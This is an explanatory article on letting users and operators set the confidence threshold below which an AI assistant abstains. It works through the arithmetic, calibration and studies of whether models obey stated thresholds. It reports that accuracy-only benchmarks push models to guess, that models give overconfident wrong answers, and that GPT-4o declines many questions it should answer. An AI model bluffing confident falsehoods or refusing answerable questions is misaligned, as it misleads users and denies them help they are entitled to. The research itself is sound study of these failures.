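# Letting users and operators set an AI assistant's abstention threshold

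## What an abstention threshold is and what can be set

An AI assistant abstains when it declines to answer a question because its answer may be wrong, for example by saying "I don't know". Its abstention threshold is the probability of being correct below which it should abstain. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which produce fluent text whether or not they have the facts, so a wrong answer often has the same tone as a right one. Abstaining prevents some errors, but an assistant that abstains at every doubt will also withhold many correct answers.

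How much doubt should stop an assistant from answering depends on what the answer is for. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. Training largely determines how readily a model answers, but it cannot cover every such case. The alternative is to let users or operators set the threshold, since they are closer to the case. An operator is the business or developer that deploys the assistant and writes its standing instructions. Users or operators might state a threshold in the instructions, pick a cautious or a forthcoming mode, or adjust a setting in software outside the model. Whether this helps depends on whether models follow the threshold and whether people choose it well.

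Suppose a kitchen appliance shop puts an assistant on its website, and in one day customers ask it 100 questions, such as whether a dishwasher fits under a standard counter or which fuse an oven needs. The assistant answers 70 of them, 59 correctly, and says that it doesn't know the answers to the other 30. Its coverage, the share of questions that it answers, is 70%. Its answered accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct, is 59 out of 70, or 84%. Together, these two figures are the assistant's operating point. A stricter threshold would lower coverage and, if the assistant's more confident answers are at all more likely to be correct, raise answered accuracy.

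### From the cost of an error to a threshold

Most people would agree that a correct answer is better than none and that no answer is better than a wrong one. OpenAI's guidance for its models as of December 2025 contained that ranking, as Kalai and colleagues note, and little more. A ranking isn't enough to decide when to answer, because that depends on how much better or worse each outcome is than the others.

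Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. If the assistant has a probability p of being correct on some question, answering earns 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. The expected score of answering is therefore

p − (1 − p)L

and the score of silence is 0. Answering pays when the expression is above zero, which rearranges to

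p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold, t. Penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Run backwards, the formula becomes L = t/(1 − t), so a person who asks for 90% certainty is treating a wrong answer as nine times as bad as a correct one is good. (The 2025 preprint of the same article, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), puts the penalty for t = 0.75 at 2. That is a slip; 0.75/0.25 is 3.)

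Only the ratio matters here, and the shop could calculate it from its accounts. If a correct answer saves a 5-dollar phone call and a wrong one leads to a return that costs 45 dollars, L is 9.

The formula also gives the average loss from a bad decision, which *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives as (1 + L) times the distance between p and t. At L = 9, answering a question with p = 0.7 scores 2 points lower on average than declining it, and answering one with p = 0.3 scores 6 points lower. Declining a question with p = 0.95 gives up half a point on average. Misjudgments near the threshold therefore lose little. When L is high, nearly all the large losses come from answering, because a needless answer can lose up to L points while a needless refusal gives up at most 1.

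Abstention thresholds predate language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the optimum rule for pattern-recognition systems that may refuse to classify an input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the modern statement of Chow's rule. An error has a penalty of 1, a rejection has a penalty of c, and the system should reject whenever its most probable class has a probability of 1 − c or less. This expresses the same preference as the error penalty L on another scale, with c = 1/(1 + L), so L = 9 corresponds to c = 0.1.

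*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that if c is 0.2, the system has to determine only whether its probability of being correct is above 0.8. Whether the true figure is above 0.88 or above 0.96 makes no difference. A yes-or-no judgment is therefore enough when the developer has fixed the threshold, but an assistant that lets users choose any threshold needs a graded estimate of its own reliability, which is considerably more demanding.

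### The same hundred questions under different thresholds

Suppose the shop's 100 questions fall into three groups. The assistant has a 0.95 chance of answering correctly on 40 of them, a 0.7 chance on 30, and a 0.3 chance on the other 30. With a threshold of 0, it answers everything and gets 68 right on average (38 + 21 + 9). With a threshold of 0.5, it skips the hardest group and gets 59 out of 70 right, which is the operating point described earlier. With a threshold of 0.9, it answers only the easiest group and gets 38 out of 40 right.

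| Policy | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 100 | 68 | 32 | **68** | 36 | −220 |
| t = 0.5 | 70 | 59 | 11 | 59 | **48** | −40 |
| t = 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 38 | 36 | **20** |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each threshold scores best only at its own penalty. The assistant's knowledge is the same in every row, so none of these policies makes it a better assistant overall. The control can also be coarse. Any threshold from 0.7 to just under 0.95 yields the same 40 answers, so a customer who moved the setting from 0.75 to 0.9 would see no difference.

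The bottom row is the always-abstain baseline, which is the score of a policy that never answers. A policy scores above this baseline only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is above L/(1 + L), the same fraction as before, because only then do its correct answers gain more points than its wrong answers lose.

Real models have often scored worse than they would have by leaving every question unanswered. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without telling them how errors would count. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. o4-mini scores higher if only correct answers count, but lower if each error loses more than about a twelfth of a point. At L = 1, where each error loses one point, GPT-5-mini scores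 −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −56.2, while answering nothing would score zero. Four stronger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) took the same questions with the scoring rule stated in each one, and all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

At L = 1 the best current models are well clear of the baseline. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in effect uses that penalty for the net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and 79% of questions correct, which implies that about 12% of its responses are wrong. Its answered accuracy is then at most 87% or so, which is ample for L = 1 and a little short of the 90% that L = 9 demands. (Nobody told the model that errors would cost nine points, and it might have held back more if they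 had.)

The same page ranks models by "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%, while the figures for Fable 5.2 imply a rate above 50%. A model that never answered would have a perfect 0%, so choosing a metric also sets a threshold, even if unintentionally.

### Four things a person could set

A control marked "caution" could set at least four quantities: a minimum confidence for each answer, a maximum error rate among the answers, a level of coverage, or the penalty for an error. People confuse these in ordinary speech. For example, "be 90% sure" sets the first and "get no more than 10% wrong" sets the second, and the two produce different behavior on the shop's questions.

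With a minimum confidence of 0.9, the assistant answers only the 40 easiest questions, with 2 expected errors, a rate of 5%. With a 10% cap on the error rate instead, it can also answer ten questions from the 0.7 group, which brings the total to 50 answers and 5 expected errors, exactly at the cap. Each of those ten answers has a 30% chance of being wrong, but the low error rate on the easier questions keeps the overall rate within the cap.

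At L = 9 the 50 answers score 45 − 45 = 0, no better than silence. This is because an assistant that uses all of a 10% cap has an answered accuracy of 90%, which is the break-even point at that penalty. A cap may still suit the shop, which cares about its average over thousands of customers, but it suits the customer with the oven fuse less well if that question is one of the ten.

Researchers also use the error cap to measure performance. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of models in African languages, takes a model's error rate in English as the cap. It then measures how many questions the model can answer in another language without exceeding that cap, if it drops its least confident answers first. For earlier image classifiers and similar systems, *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) made the cap something a person could set. Its method takes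 a desired error rate and looks for the highest coverage that meets it, with a statistical guarantee.

An operator would set coverage instead if, for instance, the shop had staff to handle only 50 unanswered questions a day. On the original questions, the best way to reach 50% coverage is to give the same 50 answers that the 10% cap allows. The two settings lead to different sets of answers when the questions change. For example, a new product line might make them harder, with 20 questions at 0.95, 30 at 0.7 and 50 at 0.3.

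| Setting | Original questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum confidence of 0.9 (or L = 9) | 40 answers, 2 wrong | 20 answers, 1 wrong |
| At most 10% of answers wrong | 50 answers, 5 wrong | 25 answers, 2.5 wrong |
| Coverage of 50% | 50 answers, 5 wrong | 50 answers, 10 wrong |

The coverage setting holds the number of answers steady and lets the errors double. The other settings cut the number of answers instead.

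The cost of an error shares a row with minimum confidence because the formula converts one into the other. An error cap or a coverage level is hard to choose sensibly without some idea of how difficult the questions are and how good the assistant is. To set the cost of an error, a person needs to know how much a wrong answer would matter in their own situation. That cost can vary between questions, since a wrong fuse is worse than a wrong color, and a single number for the whole conversation ignores this variation.

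*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proves that setting a penalty for declining to answer, capping the error rate and guaranteeing coverage all lead to the same kind of strategy. The assistant gives its best available answer when its uncertainty is below a cut-off, declines when it is above, and chooses at random when it is exactly at the cut-off. Under the shop's 10% cap, the 30 questions in the 0.7 group fall at the cut-off, and the assistant would answer each of them with a probability of one third.

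Each cut-off gives the assistant a coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and an error rate among those answers. Plotted together, these pairs form a curve. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call this exchange of coverage for accuracy the risk-coverage trade-off. Changing the setting moves the assistant along its curve, but it cannot produce the better curve needed to get more answers with fewer errors.

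### What the confidence figure has to get right

The arithmetic so far used true probabilities, but an actual assistant has only estimates of them. One such estimate is verbal confidence, the probability of being correct that the model states in words or numbers. Two properties of these estimates matter, and an assistant's estimates can have either without the other.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers given with that confidence that are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than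 chance, and 1 means it is perfect. For the shop's original questions, the AUROC is 0.83, with ties counting half.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the simplest case of calibration without discrimination, a model that assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. If the shop's assistant assigned 0.68 to all 100 answers, its confidence would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would answer every question at any threshold below 0.68 and none at any threshold above it.

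In the reverse case, an assistant ranks its answers well but reports its confidence on a bad scale. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) illustrates this with a pair of answers. Suppose the shop's assistant reports 0.99, 0.96 and 0.92 for its three groups. The order is right, but every answer now passes a threshold of 0.9, and the assistant scores −220 at L = 9.

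This second fault is much easier to repair. Someone with a record of past answers can relabel 0.92 as 0.3, and so on up the scale. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* points out that relabeling scores without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged. Relabeling is therefore safe, but it can't help a model that ranks its answers badly.

Ranking is where current models seem to be limited. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5%, it must discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it drops below 5% only from 0.95 upward, which is beyond any method they found for such questions. (The shop pays a similar price. Going from 32% errors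 to 5% costs it 30 of its 68 correct answers.)

Yona and colleagues conclude that the choice between answering and abstaining is too narrow, and that models should give doubtful answers with an honest hedge. This is a fair objection to relying on a threshold alone, but it is weaker when other software acts on the answer and no one reads the hedge.

A model can abstain at the right rate but on the wrong problems. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide before each mathematics problem whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One version chose to solve 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% it could actually solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, slightly fewer than if it had attempted every problem. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for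 each right decision, decided correctly 87.8% of the time.

Overconfidence does the most damage at strict settings, where a person has asked for the most protection. Suppose the shop's assistant still reports 0.95 for its 40 easiest questions but gets only 80% of them right. With the threshold at 0.9, it answers all 40 and gets 8 wrong, so at L = 9 it scores 32 − 72 = −40. Abstaining on all 40 would have scored 0. The well-calibrated assistant also scored −40 at this penalty with a threshold of 0.5, so overconfidence has removed all the benefit of the stricter setting.

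Gaps much wider than this one occur in practice. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions designed to be very hard, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 0.89, with a calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of 0.50. The figures for GPT-4.1-mini were 0.91 and 0.84. This is a harsh test, but hard questions are also the ones where a threshold is needed.

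*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. An assistant that is overconfident about wiring but accurate about dimensions might likewise need a stricter threshold for wiring. Setting separate thresholds requires a record of right and wrong answers in each area, which the shop could collect but a single customer could not.

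## The proposal to state the threshold in the instructions

The best-known argument for telling a model its threshold began as a proposal for grading models. In September 2025, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology suggested in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that test questions should include an "explicit confidence target", meaning how sure the model has to be before it answers. In the version that Nature published in April 2026, they call a question an "open rubric" if it makes clear how errors and abstentions affect the score.

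### Why a hidden penalty cannot guide a model

The argument starts with benchmarks, the sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. Most of them award a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. Guessing is then always the best strategy, because an abstention earns zero while at least one possible answer must have some chance of being correct. OpenAI's web summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. If it guesses September 10, it has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, and over thousands of questions such guesses lift its score above that of a more careful model.

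Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Even there, an admission of ignorance might get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with some made-up facts gets 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to help choose training data, methods and finished models, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks encourage models to guess. Their survey doesn't measure how much of the guessing in deployed models comes from this scoring.

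The obvious remedy is to subtract points for errors, but someone has to decide how many. Subtracting one point makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence. Kalai and colleagues think this is arguably better than a threshold of zero, but not right everywhere. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error causes, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Developers would be unlikely to agree on one number.

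Researchers who penalize errors have usually done so only when grading, without telling the model. Suppose someone grades the kitchen shop's assistant on its original 100 questions three times, with penalties of 0, 1 and 9, and never tells it which penalty applies. The assistant then has to use the same policy each time. Its best choice is to answer only the 40 easiest questions, which scores 38, 36 and 20, an average of about 31. Knowing the penalty would let it answer 100, 70 and 40 questions in turn and score 68, 48 and 20, an average of about 45, which is 14 points higher.

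This is why the preprint recommends stating the penalty. One model may be best at every penalty level if the penalty is stated, but if it is hidden, only a model that is always correct can be. The number in a test question can even be arbitrary, since the question states it and the grader can apply it objectively. The preprint also recommends adding these statements to established benchmarks, such as the software-repair test SWE-bench, because developers could ignore a separate test for hallucination.

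### Two wordings for the same threshold

Under the preprint's sample wording, the model should answer only if its confidence is above t. The wording also includes the scores: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 75%, the model therefore loses 3 points for a mistake.

For their tests in the Nature article, Kalai and colleagues used a shorter note in brackets after the question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reuses it word for word. At a threshold of 75%, the note begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and adds that an abstention counts as 75% correct. At a threshold of zero, it begins "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure."

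Deducting 3 points for an error implies the same threshold as giving 75% credit for an abstention. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third scale that also implies this threshold.

| Outcome | Errors cost 3 points | Abstaining earns 75% credit | Third scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −3 | 0 | −0.75 |
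| Average score from answering, if the chance of being correct is p | 4p − 3 | p | p − 0.75 |
| Answering beats abstaining when | p > 0.75 | p > 0.75 | p > 0.75 |

Subtracting 0.75 from every score in the second column and dividing by 0.25 gives the first column. In general, the conversion subtracts t and divides by 1 − t. This shifts and stretches all the scores equally, so it cannot change which choice has the higher average.

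Kalai and colleagues chose the abstention reward for the Nature article because they find its incentive easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be correct. A small comparison suggested that models performed similarly with the reward and penalty wordings.

The choice of scale does affect how results look. With abstention rewards, a policy that never answers scores t instead of zero. At a threshold of 0.9, the shop's well-calibrated assistant scores 20 points per 100 questions on the penalty scale, which becomes 92 out of 100 on the reward scale. The overconfident version's score goes from −40 to 86, which looks respectable but is lower than the 90 it would get by never answering.

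Small changes in wording can also change what a person is asking for. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the user's target as a minimum accuracy among the answered questions, but its starting reward implies a minimum confidence for each answer. As in the shop's case, a minimum accuracy lets through doubtful answers that a minimum confidence would block.

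### From grading to control

A scoring rule inside a prompt is an instruction, so anyone who can write the prompt can use one. Kalai and colleagues suggest putting the rule in the prompt or in the system message, where operators write their standing instructions. The shop could add a line to its system message saying that a wrong answer loses nine points. An open-rubric benchmark tests whether such a line works by checking whether the same model guesses or holds back as instructed. Kalai and colleagues call this "controllable abstention".

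One of their results shows how strongly an instruction can push a model toward guessing. When they told GPT-5-mini never to abstain, the share of SimpleQA questions it left unanswered fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above the 20.2% that o4-mini got under the same rule, while its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were correct, so abstaining had been sensible for most purposes. But "never abstain" is easier to follow than a threshold of 75%, which requires the model to judge its own chances of being correct. In the article's experiment with four stronger models, abstention mostly rose with the threshold, but the models still gave too many wrong answers.

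*Why Language Models Hallucinate* introduces the term "behavioral calibration" for following whatever threshold is set. A behaviorally calibrated model abstains when its probability of being correct is below the stated target and answers otherwise. (The preprint mistakenly has "greater than the target" as the condition for abstaining.) In a December 2025 talk, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala noted that the target could change with the context.

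The model doesn't have to report a probability, so an auditor can judge it by its behavior alone. The auditor asks the same questions at several thresholds and compares the rates of correct and wrong answers. This also avoids relying on the probability the model assigns to any one sentence, which is a poor guide to whether the fact is correct because a model can phrase a correct answer in many ways.

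Moon derives two further checks. As the threshold rises, coverage must not rise, and the model must not answer a question that it declined at a lower threshold. Both apply only if the threshold doesn't change the model's belief about its answer. Passing them is necessary but not sufficient, because an assistant that acted on a threshold of 0.3 when told 0.5, and on 0.5 when told 0.9, would pass both while answering far too often.

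According to He and colleagues, earlier researchers argued that a model's limited capacity forces it to specialize in one attitude to risk. However, He and colleagues also trained a single model that abstains more as the stated target rises.

### What people do when exams penalize errors

Kalai and colleagues compare their proposal to exams in which students know how wrong answers count and guess accordingly. The preprint's examples include India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Such exams are weaker precedents than they seem, because their penalties are often mild. A common formula sets the penalty so that a random guess earns nothing on average. With five options this means a quarter of a point, which implies a threshold of only 20%. In *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993), Budescu and Bar-Hillel show that under such formulas a student who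 wants the highest expected score never gains by leaving a question blank. For students who are less than fully rational, or who have other goals, they consider adequate instructions very hard to write. They therefore prefer to count only correct answers, which is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues want to replace. (Their concern was measuring what students know, and a lucky guess in an exam doesn't lead anyone to fit the wrong fuse.)

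Students do leave questions blank, often for reasons the formula doesn't include. Karle, Engelmann and Peitz (2020), in *Student Performance and Loss Aversion*, measured students' loss aversion by having them choose between lotteries. About three months later, the more loss-averse students left more exam questions unanswered and scored worse when errors carried a penalty. In the hypothetical tests of *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* (2002), participants were more willing to guess when they expected a low grade or when the scoring rule emphasized losses. *A test taker's gamble* found that students who entered a test with a borderline pass became more cautious. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* proves that penalties for errors and rewards for omissions are equivalent only for risk-neutral people, and its field experiment suggests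 that risk aversion explains the differences in students' behavior. Risk aversion can have little effect on grades, however. Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022), in *Hit or Miss?*, found that women and high-ability candidates in the Turkish university entrance exam were more risk-averse but lost few points because of it. Akyol and colleagues favor penalties because they reduce guessing. In a randomized exam with more than 500 Spanish undergraduates, *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* also found that risk aversion affected answering but not overall scores. The exam evidence therefore supports stating a penalty to discourage guessing, but gives little reason to expect test takers to apply the exact threshold or to treat two equivalent wordings alike.

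### Objections to the proposal

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify a confidence threshold in real prompts, so a benchmark without one is closer to ordinary use. This is a substantial limitation, because a model could follow every stated threshold perfectly and still bluff when nobody states one. Operators can partly solve this, since one line in a system message applies to all their users. The developer still has to choose a default for everyone else, and the proposal doesn't settle what it should be.

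A capable assistant might also be able to infer the stakes, as an engineer knows without a numerical penalty that an elevator's capacity matters. Kalai and colleagues accept that benchmarks with hidden, context-specific penalties could test this ability, though they consider it challenging to assess different harms. Some questions, however, don't contain enough information to judge the stakes. A customer who asks which fuse an oven needs may be about to install it, or may be an electrician who will check the label anyway. A stated threshold can distinguish these cases. But it doesn't adjust when the same customer asks about a fuse and then about a color, so the model's own judgment of the stakes would help there. An operator could combine the two by setting a general threshold and asking the model to be stricter about dangerous matters, but an auditor would then find it harder to tell whether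 an abstention reflected good judgment or a failure to follow the threshold.

The division into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions is also too coarse for much of what assistants write, especially long answers. The preprint calls it a "false trichotomy" but defends it as an improvement on benchmarks that recognize only right and wrong. Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 factual claims, each with a 95% chance of being correct. If one false claim makes the whole biography wrong, as in the preprint's simplest treatment, and the errors are independent, the biography has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of being entirely correct. At a threshold of 50%, the model should refuse to write it, although on average 19 of the 20 claims would be true and most readers would rather have it. Applying the threshold to each claim separately would let the model keep the reliable claims and omit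 the doubtful ones, but someone would then have to decide how much each claim is worth.

Behavioral calibration offers a partial answer for shorter replies. The preprint describes the aim as finding the most useful response in which the model has at least the required confidence. A model that is unsure whether a birthday is September 30 could answer "sometime in autumn". At a strict threshold, the shop's assistant might tell a customer where to find the fuse rating on the oven instead of the rating itself. This is better than a bare "I don't know", but the simple scoring rule no longer covers it, because a vague correct answer is worth less than an exact one. Hedged answers, which Yona and colleagues would prefer to abstention, raise the same difficulty. A grader has to decide whether "I would guess 13 amps" counts as an answer and, if it is wrong, how much the hedge reduces the penalty.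 Kalai and colleagues leave this to future work.

The most serious practical objection to stating a threshold is that the model may be unable to apply it. Stating the rule gives the model an incentive, but, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes, it doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of success. InfoQ (2025) reports a stronger objection from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, who thinks that models understand what they write too poorly to check whether it is true.

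In its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI replies that a model needs much less computation to be calibrated than to be accurate. A small model that knows no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in that language. OpenAI acknowledges that a model that knows some Māori has a harder task, because it has to determine its confidence. A threshold matters most in that case. Marcus's claim is too strong, since models' confidence signals rank correct answers above wrong ones considerably better than chance. But a signal can rank answers usefully and still not give confidence values accurate enough to compare with a stated threshold.

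Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and found that the confidence of most versions gave a usable ranking of their answers, but the figures they stated were far too high. When Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, the probability it assigned to "true", known as P(True), had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.83. In most versions, the confidence stated in words ranked the answers almost as well. But in nine of the 12 versions, at least 84% of the stated figures were 90% or higher, although the 12 versions got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer. If a model with such inflated figures applied them faithfully, an instruction to answer only when more than 75% confident would stop very few of its wrong answers.

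## Do models abstain more when told that errors cost more?

To follow a stated threshold, a model has to abstain more as the threshold rises and stop answering at roughly the right point. Researchers have tested existing models on both, without training them for the task. When the prompt stated the threshold as a percentage, most models abstained more as it rose. When the prompt gave only the score for each outcome, their abstention rates changed much less. In both cases, the models usually stopped answering at the wrong point, some too late and some too early.

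### When the prompt states a threshold

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions. They asked each question without a scoring rule and then with their bracketed note at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and averaged two attempts per question. In all cases but one, the models abstained more at a higher threshold.

The scores at L = 1, where the threshold is 0.5, give an idea of the benefit. The article reports the correct answers and the net scores, which are enough to calculate the shares of wrong answers and unanswered questions.

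| Model | Correct, no rule | Wrong, no rule | Unanswered, no rule | Net score, no rule | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 | 14 |

Stating the rule helped every model, although Gemini 3 Pro gained only 3 points. Claude Opus 4.5 already left about a third of the questions unanswered when the prompt didn't mention scoring. When it was told never to abstain, its correct answers rose from 37% to 46%. The same instruction had made GPT-5-mini answer nearly every question, so a prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains.

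All four models scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, which means that fewer than 75% of each model's answers were correct at the lower threshold and fewer than 90% at the higher one. Without any rule, 72% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers were correct, so at a threshold of 0.75 it could have broken even by withholding about five of its 28 wrong answers per hundred questions, if it lost no correct ones. It abstained more than a threshold of zero would imply, but it evidently didn't pick the right questions to skip.

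A model with a negative score may have overestimated its chances of being right and applied the threshold correctly to those estimates, or it may have estimated its chances well and ignored the threshold. To tell which happened, a researcher needs a measure of the model's confidence on each question.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) took such a measure in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. At first the models had to choose an option. The researchers recorded the probability that each model assigned to its choice, then used a separate set of questions to rescale these probabilities to match the model's accuracy.

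They then asked the same questions again, but this time told the model to silently rate its chance of being correct, output its answer if that chance was above T%, and output "5" if it was below. T ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The model could output only a number, so it had almost no room to reason.

Abstention rose with the threshold in all four models, although Gemma's rate barely changed until the researchers reworded the prompt. But GPT-4o abstained far too often at low thresholds. Moon notes that it declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, the best one always has at least a 25% chance of being correct, so a compliant model would have answered every question.

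### What GPT-4o does when it is 80% sure

Kumaran and colleagues summarized each model's behavior in a formula. Leaving out a small adjustment for the difficulty of the question, the probability of abstaining is

1 / (1 + exp(−(T − T₅₀) / τ)), where T₅₀ = shift + scale × confidence.

T₅₀ is the stated threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. The scale measures how much weight the model's confidence gets relative to the stated threshold, and the shift moves the switching point up or down regardless of confidence. A compliant model would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, so at 80% confidence it would switch at a threshold of 80%. The policy temperature, τ, measures how gradual the switch is. When τ is near zero, the model changes abruptly from answering to abstaining, while at higher values it might do either across a wide band of thresholds.

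For GPT-4o, the scale is 1.80, the shift is −97.6 and the policy temperature is 31. When GPT-4o is 80% sure, T₅₀ is therefore 1.80 × 80 − 97.6, or about 46%. This means it abstains half the time when the user sets a threshold of 46%, even though its confidence is 34 points higher.

The same calculation works for the other models whose fitted values are in the table below. The last two columns apply the formula to an answer the model is 80% confident in.

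| Model | Scale | Shift | Policy temperature | T₅₀ | Abstains at T = 50% | Abstains at T = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant model | 1 | 0 | near 0 | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 | 46% | 53% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 16.6 | 54% | 45% | 90% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 | 76% | 34% | 59% |

Kumaran and colleagues consider DeepSeek essentially well calibrated because its scale is near 1 and its shift is small. Its switching point is well calibrated, but because its policy temperature is high, changing the threshold has only a weak effect on its decisions. On a question like this one, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should change its decision from answering to abstaining, but it only raises the chance of abstaining from 34% to 59%.

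GPT-4o's scale and shift partly offset each other, so neither is very informative alone. Together they put its switching point, T₅₀, below its confidence at every level. Even when GPT-4o is certain, T₅₀ is only 82%. When it is less than about 54% sure, it abstains more often than not even at a threshold of zero. Kumaran and colleagues think GPT-4o behaves as if errors were worse than needless abstentions. The prompt may have contributed, since it described abstaining as seeking advice from an "oracle" model, which makes it sound desirable.

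To see what this would mean in practice, suppose the kitchen shop's assistant knows its true chances on the original 100 questions but decides as GPT-4o did. (The formula comes from multiple-choice questions, so this is only an illustration.)

| Stated threshold | Compliant: answers | Compliant: accuracy | Compliant: score | Like GPT-4o: answers | Like GPT-4o: accuracy | Like GPT-4o: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
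| 0.5 (L = 1) | 70 | 84% | 48 | 39 | 86% | 28 |
| 0.75 (L = 3) | 40 | 95% | 32 | 26 | 88% | 13 |
| 0.9 (L = 9) | 40 | 95% | 20 | 19 | 89% | −2 |

At the strictest setting, the assistant that behaves like GPT-4o declines 81 questions and still scores lower than it would by declining every question. It declines most of the easy questions, but because its decisions are erratic, it still gives a few doubtful answers. Raising the threshold would hardly make its answers more reliable, though the shop might conclude that the setting worked because coverage fell. In GPT-4o's real results, too, each ten-point increase in the threshold raised accuracy on the questions it answered by only about one point.

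### When the prompt states only the points

If a prompt gives a scoring rule but no threshold, the model has to work out how sure it needs to be to answer. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models that are now old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The multiple-choice questions came from medical licensing exams (MedQA), a broad test of 57 subjects (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The prompt gave the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, told the model to score as high as possible, and let it reason before deciding.

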